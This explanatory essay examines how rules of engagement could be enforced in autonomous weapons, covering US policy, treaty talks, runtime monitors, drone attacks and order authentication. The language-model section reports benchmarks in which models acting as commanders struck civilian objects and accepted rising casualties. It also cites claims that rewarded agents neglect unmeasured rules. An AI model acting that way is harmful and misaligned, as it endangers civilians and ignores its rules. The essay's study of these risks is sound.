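Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes a broader role for ROE in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ROE could set the zone in which operators may use a system, list its permitted tasks, impose time checks, and name targets it must or must not engage. They could also state whether a person controls the system directly, shares control with it or only supervises it. If something unexpected happens, they could require the system to alert its operator and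 the operator to ask a superior.

Software can enforce a zone, a time or a list of targets, but the duty to ask a superior falls on the operator. Vestner gives no sample rules, so here is an invented pair for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to dive on:

- **For the operator:** "Operators may use loitering munitions against armored vehicles in area Delta until 1800."
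- **For the weapon:** "This munition may search area Delta for 20 minutes for tracked armored vehicles. It must disarm if it leaves the area or loses track of its position."

An operator can follow the first rule with almost any accurate munition, but the second works only if the munition can detect that it is lost. Whoever approves it therefore needs to know what the software can do.

Vestner's main argument for using ROE is that a commander at a stated level can change the limits as events develop. American policy makes it easier to change them in one direction than in the other.

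### American policy in December 2026

The main policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from its operator.

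The directive sets no maximum search time or area. A weapon that searches one field for 20 minutes and one that searches a province for a week could both comply, as long as the commander intended the search to be that long and that wide.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander who sets the area, time and target type before launch could meet that standard. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop", but the directive's wording is looser.

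Most new autonomous weapons need approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. Before fielding, they need approval again from the policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt if they fire only at equipment, not people. Supervised systems that defend uncrewed craft are also exempt.

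An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. A commander could therefore remove a type of target from the weapon's list by message the same day, but adding one might require a new review in Washington. This matches the older principle that junior commanders may tighten rules but not loosen them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarizes a federal law that requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has since approved further rules, though the panel's approval does not make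 them law.

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterward, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply.

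Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the hurry in a letter to Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such an accident so that a host country would restrict American access to its bases. An opponent who had found a weapon's firing threshold by probing could do this with little effort. AI has changed so much since January 2023 that a yearly review makes sense, but the risk is that 90 days leaves little time to find out what each deleted safeguard was preventing.

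Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

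The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. The milestones in the memo cover careers, purchasing powers and the commander's nomination, not rules for firing. Regional commanders would presumably still adapt the rules of engagement, but whoever buys the drones can also choose their default settings.

### What the treaty talks left out

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to put the limits in a treaty. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended restricting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present, with enough supervision for a person to step in. Vestner's list is similar, but a commander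 could change the limits on it, unlike those in a treaty.

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On the third day, the ICRC urged them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the negotiations from the viewpoint of a treaty supporter. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. American and Russian objections then weakened the text. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

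The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, and that any one of them can block the result under the consensus rule. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in 1997 and secured a treaty, but neither the United States nor Russia joined it.

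International law already requires some weapons to enforce limits on themselves. Under a lost-link rule in a 1907 Hague convention, a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The United States and Russia both accepted those limits. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, so it contains no similar limits.

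### Combat-drone software

The newest American work is on uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reviews their software in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a General Atomics YFQ-42A for four hours. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands and could intervene at any time, and Sidekick carried out tasks only within those commands. The Air Force has since asked for nearly $1 billion to buy the first such aircraft.

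These tests covered flying and connecting software to aircraft, and Mako reports no weapon firing. They included a runtime monitor, which would be the most natural way to enforce an engagement limit. This separate program keeps the main one within limits engineers have tested, and switches to a backup mode or returns control to a person if the main program goes outside them.

For a limit on area, the monitor's test can be short. The weapon may continue only while

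*d* > *v* × *t* + *e*

where *d* is its distance from the edge of the area, *v* its speed, *t* the time it needs to break off, and *e* the possible error in its position. Suppose a munition may search within one kilometer of a point. It flies at 40 meters per second, needs five seconds to break off and knows its position to within 100 meters. It must then stay 300 meters inside the edge, which leaves it about half the area.

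Suppose that jamming cuts off satellite navigation and the position error grows by half a meter every second. After ten minutes the munition must stay 600 meters inside the edge and can search only 16 percent of the area. After a little over 23 minutes it has nowhere left to search and must stop, so the area limit also becomes a time limit. If the programmer had treated the error as fixed at 100 meters, the munition would keep searching and could by then be 500 meters outside the area while its recorded position was safely inside.

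In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' flight software during one three-hour flight. If each company built the engagement limits into its own program, switching programs could change the limits in midair. The limits would be safer in the common, Air Force-owned framework that connects the programs to the aircraft. Mako adds that companies' secrecy about their code restricts what government reviewers can check, and that frequent updates make it hard to keep records current.

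### Language models and targeting norms

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 benchmark, compared language models' military decisions with targeting norms in 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as commanders and chose targets over several turns. All three sometimes chose civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

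The models also accepted more expected civilian casualties as a crisis went on, with the average rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A casualty cutoff in a separate program would not have risen, which is a good reason to keep such checks outside the model.

All three models are now out of date, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The test also covered general legal norms rather than rules of engagement. A closer test would give a model numbered rules of engagement, including some that only a higher commander can release, change the rules by message halfway through, and count how often the model acted on an old or unreleased rule.

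### Arkin's ethical governor

In the 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to try to cover far more of the rules. His "ethical governor", which he demonstrated in simulation, was a program that stood between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon.

The governor first checked constraints, written in logic, that came from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The robot could fire only if no constraint prohibited it and at least one obliged it to. Requiring an obligation kept the robot from treating permission to fire as an order. The governor then went through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points, estimated the harm from each, and looked for a combination whose expected civilian harm was acceptable given the target's importance. If it found none, the robot held fire.

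In one scenario, a simulated drone found fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because the site was protected. Arkin based the scenario on a 2006 decision by American officers in Afghanistan not to attack about 190 suspected Taliban at a funeral.

A later addition compared the harm a strike caused with the harm the program had predicted, and gradually disabled the more destructive weapons when strikes did more damage than expected. Human staffs would benefit from the same check, since the American military seldom compared its own estimates with the number of people who died.

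The simulation gave the robot much of the information that is hardest to get in war, including what it was looking at, and a person had to score each target's importance. The governor is therefore good evidence that software can consistently apply constraints to facts it already has, but weak evidence that a robot could judge proportionality on a battlefield.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

Weapons already in use apply much simpler limits. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area chosen by its operators and dives on radars whose signals match a stored list. It does not check whether people are nearby. Vestner mentions an allegation that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone hunted people in Libya in March 2020 without direct control by an operator.

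Better-documented cases came to light in 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes two in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article in favor of a treaty. In one, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area.

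By that account, the area was the only limit a person set on that attack, and it protected only people outside the field. Battery life limited how long the attack could last, whether or not anyone had set a deadline. The software must have had some way to recognize a target, but Kokhanovskyy's remark does not suggest that it could spare a soldier who was wounded or surrendering.

In July 2026 an experimental Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station and had no link to it during the flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

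The known limit in this case was the type of target, which controlled what the drone looked for but had no effect when it hit something else on the way. A fuze that stayed unarmed until the camera had matched a propane tank might have prevented some of the deaths, although targeting a gas station near civilians would still have been dangerous. Directive 3000.09 offers the alternative of asking the operator, but that would have been useless without a link to the operator.

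Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it is hard to hold the operators responsible for the deaths because they "selected a target category, not a victim". Defenders of existing law answer that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for taking precautions first. That seems right for the choice of target and the decision to fly without a link, since people made both before launch.

### How far enforcement has come

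In the table, "fielded" means that armed forces use the mechanism in service, and "tested" covers flights and simulations. An early example of approval is the coded lock, which American nuclear weapons have carried since the 1960s. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon until higher command sends the code.

| Limit | Machine enforcement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Fielded | Harpy's search area | Jamming makes the weapon's position uncertain |
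| Time | Fielded | Self-destructing mines | On many drones the battery sets the limit, not a commander |
| Target class | Fielded | Harpy's list of radar signals | Matching a type does not make an attack lawful |
| Weapon | Tested in simulation | Ethical governor | A munition with one warhead has nothing to choose between |
| Identification standard | Partly fielded | Aegis blocks a launch after a valid friendly reply | The software can lose the reply |
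| Approval level | Fielded for crewed systems; proposed for drones | Coded locks on nuclear weapons; Patriot's semi-automatic mode | Approval from a distance needs a working link |
| Intent | Tested in simulation | Program that judged the purpose of drone flights correctly 72 percent of the time | Signs of attack may appear only seconds before impact |
| Proportionality | Tested in simulation | Ethical governor | A person must first put a number on the target's importance |

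## What is lost when a machine enforces a rule written for people?

Weapons already enforce limits that require little human involvement, such as the edge of a search area or a list of radar signals. But most rules of engagement work only if the people applying them have time to ask permission, hear about changes, notice when an order makes no sense and check the target again before firing. All four become harder when software applies the rule.

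### Forty seconds to ask permission

Suppose a base detects a missile 25 kilometers away, approaching at 250 meters per second, roughly the speed of a subsonic cruise missile. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The defenders want to hit it at least 5 kilometers out, a point it will reach after 80 seconds. An interceptor that averages 500 meters per second needs 10 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch by the 70th second. If identifying the missile takes 30 seconds, the crew has 40 seconds left to ask permission to fire.

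That allows only one shot. To see a miss and fire again, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor by the 40th second, which leaves 10 seconds to ask.

| | Missile at 250 m/s | Drone at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to arrival | 100 s | 500 s |
| Detection to the 5 km point | 80 s | 400 s |
| Left for approval, one shot | 40 s | 360 s |
| Left for approval, with time for a second shot | 10 s | 338 s |

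Public records seldom show how long an approval took. The captain of the Vincennes took about a minute to get his superior's agreement to fire. That would be too slow for this missile but easily fast enough for the drone. After the Gettysburg's first launch, the strike group took almost five minutes to order a stop.

A person can approve firing at an incoming missile only in advance, by setting the conditions under which the system fires. The captain of the Vincennes hesitated for more than a minute before firing, and approval in advance removes the chance to hesitate.

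Lack of time is a poor reason to leave people out of the decision to fire on a single drone, but a better one when twelve drones arrive together, because an officer who needs a minute for each could approve only five in time. A commander could require the system to get human approval whenever more than two minutes remain, and otherwise let it fire without approval.

### When the order does not arrive

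A change in weapons control status has to reach every unit. American crews that lose contact keep their last status, but they can still look at the sky and judge how the battle is going. A machine that loses contact does whatever its programmer chose for that situation.

Suppose headquarters has set 30 automated launchers to weapons free. At 14:00 it orders them to weapons tight because friendly aircraft are returning. One launcher lost its link at 13:50 and never receives the order.

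| Setting for a lost link | Friendly aircraft | People the launcher protects | What jamming achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last state | At risk until the link returns | Still protected | Blocks the order to stop |
| Fall back to hold | Safe from this launcher | Exposed at once | Switches off the defense at once |
| Permission expires 20 minutes after last contact | At risk from 14:00 to 14:10 | Exposed from 14:10 | Switches off the defense after 20 minutes |

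Aircrews bear most of the risk if a launcher keeps its last permission to fire after losing its communications link, and people on the ground bear most of it if the launcher stops firing. Letting the permission expire after a set time divides the risk between them. That time limit is both the longest the launcher can act on a canceled permission and how long an enemy must jam the link to stop it from firing. A shorter limit protects aircrews but also helps the enemy, so a commander should choose the limit, not an engineer.

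The best setting may also depend on the target. Permission to fire at ballistic missiles could last longer than permission to fire at airplanes, because friendly aircraft rarely fly like ballistic missiles. This requires the software to distinguish missiles from airplanes, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

Wood (2026) gives the example of a weapon programmed to deactivate itself an hour after launch. A launcher can stay where it is when its permission to fire expires, but a loitering munition has to come down, so its planners must also choose where it will land or explode.

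These comparisons are reasoning, not test results. Armed forces do not appear to have published trials of the three settings in autonomous weapons.

### Proving that an order is real

An enemy who forged a "weapons free" order could make a launcher shoot at its own side's aircraft, and a forged "hold" order could switch off the defense just before an attack. A crew that receives a strange order can call back, ask another unit or recognize that the voice is wrong. Software can check only what the message contains, so the order must carry proof of its origin.

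Orders are usually authenticated with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any receiver can check. But an enemy could record Monday's genuine "weapons free" order and retransmit it on Thursday, when the status is "weapons tight", and the signature would still be valid. Each order therefore also needs a serial number higher than the last and an expiry time.

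The launcher must also check that the signer has the authority to give the order. Even a genuine signature from a battalion commander is not enough to release a rule that the force commander has retained. Commanders could require two officers' signatures to loosen a status but only one to tighten it. If an enemy captures a signing key, headquarters has to order every launcher to stop accepting it, and a launcher without a communications link will not receive the order.

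### "Shoot all armed civilians"

When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, an American infantry company had to restore order in part of the city of Colón. Its first instruction was "Shoot all armed civilians". According to Martins, the soldiers apparently killed none of the people who carried weapons only to protect themselves. A machine enforcing that instruction would have shot them even if its sensors were perfect, because they were armed civilians.

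Before the invasion of Panama, American troops there asked their commanders whether a Panamanian soldier who aimed his rifle at them was showing hostile intent, and whether it mattered that others had often done so and never fired. Marines also objected to a rule that required a shouted warning, because they thought it would endanger sentries.

Software can be designed to refer a decision to a person when a sensor reading is doubtful, but it is much harder to design it to do so when a rule is doubtful. In Colón, software could have classified a shopkeeper with a shotgun as an armed civilian with a high confidence score, so a check for low confidence would not have referred the case to a person.

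### Martins's case against written rules

Martins called the Army's usual method a "legislative" model. Headquarters writes rules as a legislature writes laws, soldiers are supposed to look them up and interpret them, and prosecutors deal with violations. He found several faults in this:

- Commanders keep adding rules and seldom remove any, so the rules come to contradict one another. Four Army units wrote the basic self-defense rule in four different ways, and one left out hostile intent.
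- People can hold only five to nine items in working memory, and stress makes it harder to use them.
- A business executive can ask a lawyer how to read the tax code. Army commanders below brigade level had no lawyer close at hand, and units smaller than a battalion had no staff.
- Prosecutions can make soldiers too cautious. After the court-martial over the unarmed Somali man, an Army colonel wrote that some soldiers were reluctant to fire even under fire, and that it took weeks to fix this.

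Martins proposed four rules that soldiers could remember as RAMP: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure your force, and protect with deadly force only human life and property the commander names. Soldiers would practice the rules in realistic scenarios until they could apply them automatically.

Much of this critique counts in favor of machines. A program can store hundreds of rules, check them all at once and spot some contradictions before a mission. It does not freeze under fire or worry about a court-martial. Martins thought written rules suited people with time, information and advisers, such as a corps commander choosing targets from a list. A machine checking a no-strike list is in a similar position.

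The rest counts against machines. Martins quotes Hays Parks, the Army's law-of-war adviser, as writing that "no word picture can be drawn that offers an effective substitute" for the judgment of the person on the scene. Parks saw only one clear line, which an opponent crosses by firing first. A program with all the rules and no judgment is a pure example of the legislative model. If soldiers need judgment because words cannot describe every threat, a program's better memory for the rules will not remove that need.

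Engineers train machine learning systems on examples, much as sergeants train soldiers, but it is harder to know what rule a trained model has learned. A sergeant can ask a soldier to explain a bad answer in a practice scenario, and has some idea of how people generalize from one case to the next.

### Consistency and a record

The strongest argument for having machines enforce a rule is that they apply it every time. In January 1990 American soldiers in Panama City, at least one of whom had been drinking, staged a fake firefight to hide the loss of a pistol, and a stray shot killed a bystander. Their general had ordered troops not to chamber a round unless contact with an enemy or criminal was imminent, and not to load a magazine without a colonel's approval. A lock on the rifle could have enforced the need for a colonel's approval, even on a drunk soldier. But the rule on chambering a round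 required judging whether contact was imminent, and a machine that detected gunfire might have mistaken the fake firefight for a real one.

Language models lack the consistency of fixed checks. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that AI agents rewarded for finishing tasks learn to neglect rules that nobody measures. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 language models on questions drawn from American law-of-war, rules-of-engagement and ethics documents and found systematic failures.

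*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions, scores models on legal compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31 percent. A weapon that has lost its communications link can use only the software it carries, so the lower score may be more relevant. Stronger models have come out since, including small ones, but the gap between large and small models is likely to remain.

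Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent of the violations and the use of restricted weapons 11 percent, and a fixed check against a list could catch many of these. Disproportionate force, at 38 percent, and indiscriminate targeting of civilians, at 19 percent, are harder to reduce to a list.

People can also refuse an unlawful order. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusals as a sign of legal alignment. *WARBENCH* casts doubt on that measure, because a model's refusal rate on military prompts did not track how lawfully it acted when it did not refuse.

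Machines also keep better records than people. In 1990 the Army tried a first sergeant for murdering a wounded prisoner in Panama. A central question was whether the prisoner had moved as if to reach for a grenade. There was no body or autopsy report, the 18 witnesses contradicted one another, and the court-martial acquitted the sergeant. A weapon with a camera and a clock might have settled the question, as the Vincennes's tapes settled whether the airliner was descending.

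### Can anyone verify a target before launch?

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The duty also applies as customary law. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can fully meet this duty when activating a weapon that picks its own targets.

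Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the information concerns. The duty applies to each particular object, so knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a truck. When the operator activates the weapon, it has not yet found a vehicle, so the operator has no particular object to verify.

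Sari compares the Harpy with a hypothetical, more flexible weapon modeled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognize targets by camera. Sari's weapon would search an area for air-defense vehicles and artillery.

| Part of the duty | Harpy | Weapon modeled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machine detects radar signals | Machine searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | Machine compares signals with a stored list, to a certainty set beforehand | Machine compares images with learned features, to a certainty set beforehand |
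| Legal classification | People, by category, before launch | People, by category, before launch |
| Confirming this object | Machine, from the radar signal itself | Machine, from features that only stand in for the legal ones |

The difference in the last row makes the second weapon riskier. The Harpy detects the hostile radar signal that defines its target category, but the second weapon relies on a shape that may belong to something other than artillery.

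Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders before knowing which object the weapon will hit and what is near it. Sari sees three ways to comply after launch. The weapon can send its data to a person, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari thinks current AI cannot do. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or their property may be at risk, which is technically easier but greatly limits the weapon's use.

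In a 2026 paper that Sari disputes, the ICRC instead holds that people must make the legal assessments, and must do so at activation for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari replies that if only people may make these assessments, and they make them before the target exists, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

Wood defends setting limits beforehand on different grounds, arguing that if the deployer chooses the place, time and target type well, the weapon extends that person's will, even when nobody can recall it. In Wood's view, the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, matters more than the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. For example, if an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, its user can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely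 to be out.

That shows how a person can remain responsible for the weapon, but it does not verify the target. If a farmer is out at night with a bulldozer, the weapon will attack the bulldozer, however careful the user was. Wood could fairly answer that the law requires what is feasible, not certainty, and that artillery crews also fire at places they cannot see. Both arguments concern law and ethics, and neither includes data on how often such weapons select the wrong object.

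Under Sari's reading, how much a person must do depends on what is feasible. If people can verify a target more reliably than the machine and have time to do it, they must, other things being equal. An officer should therefore check the single drone in the earlier example, because there are more than five minutes to do so. For the missile, a machine could lawfully do all the checking if it can identify missiles reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.
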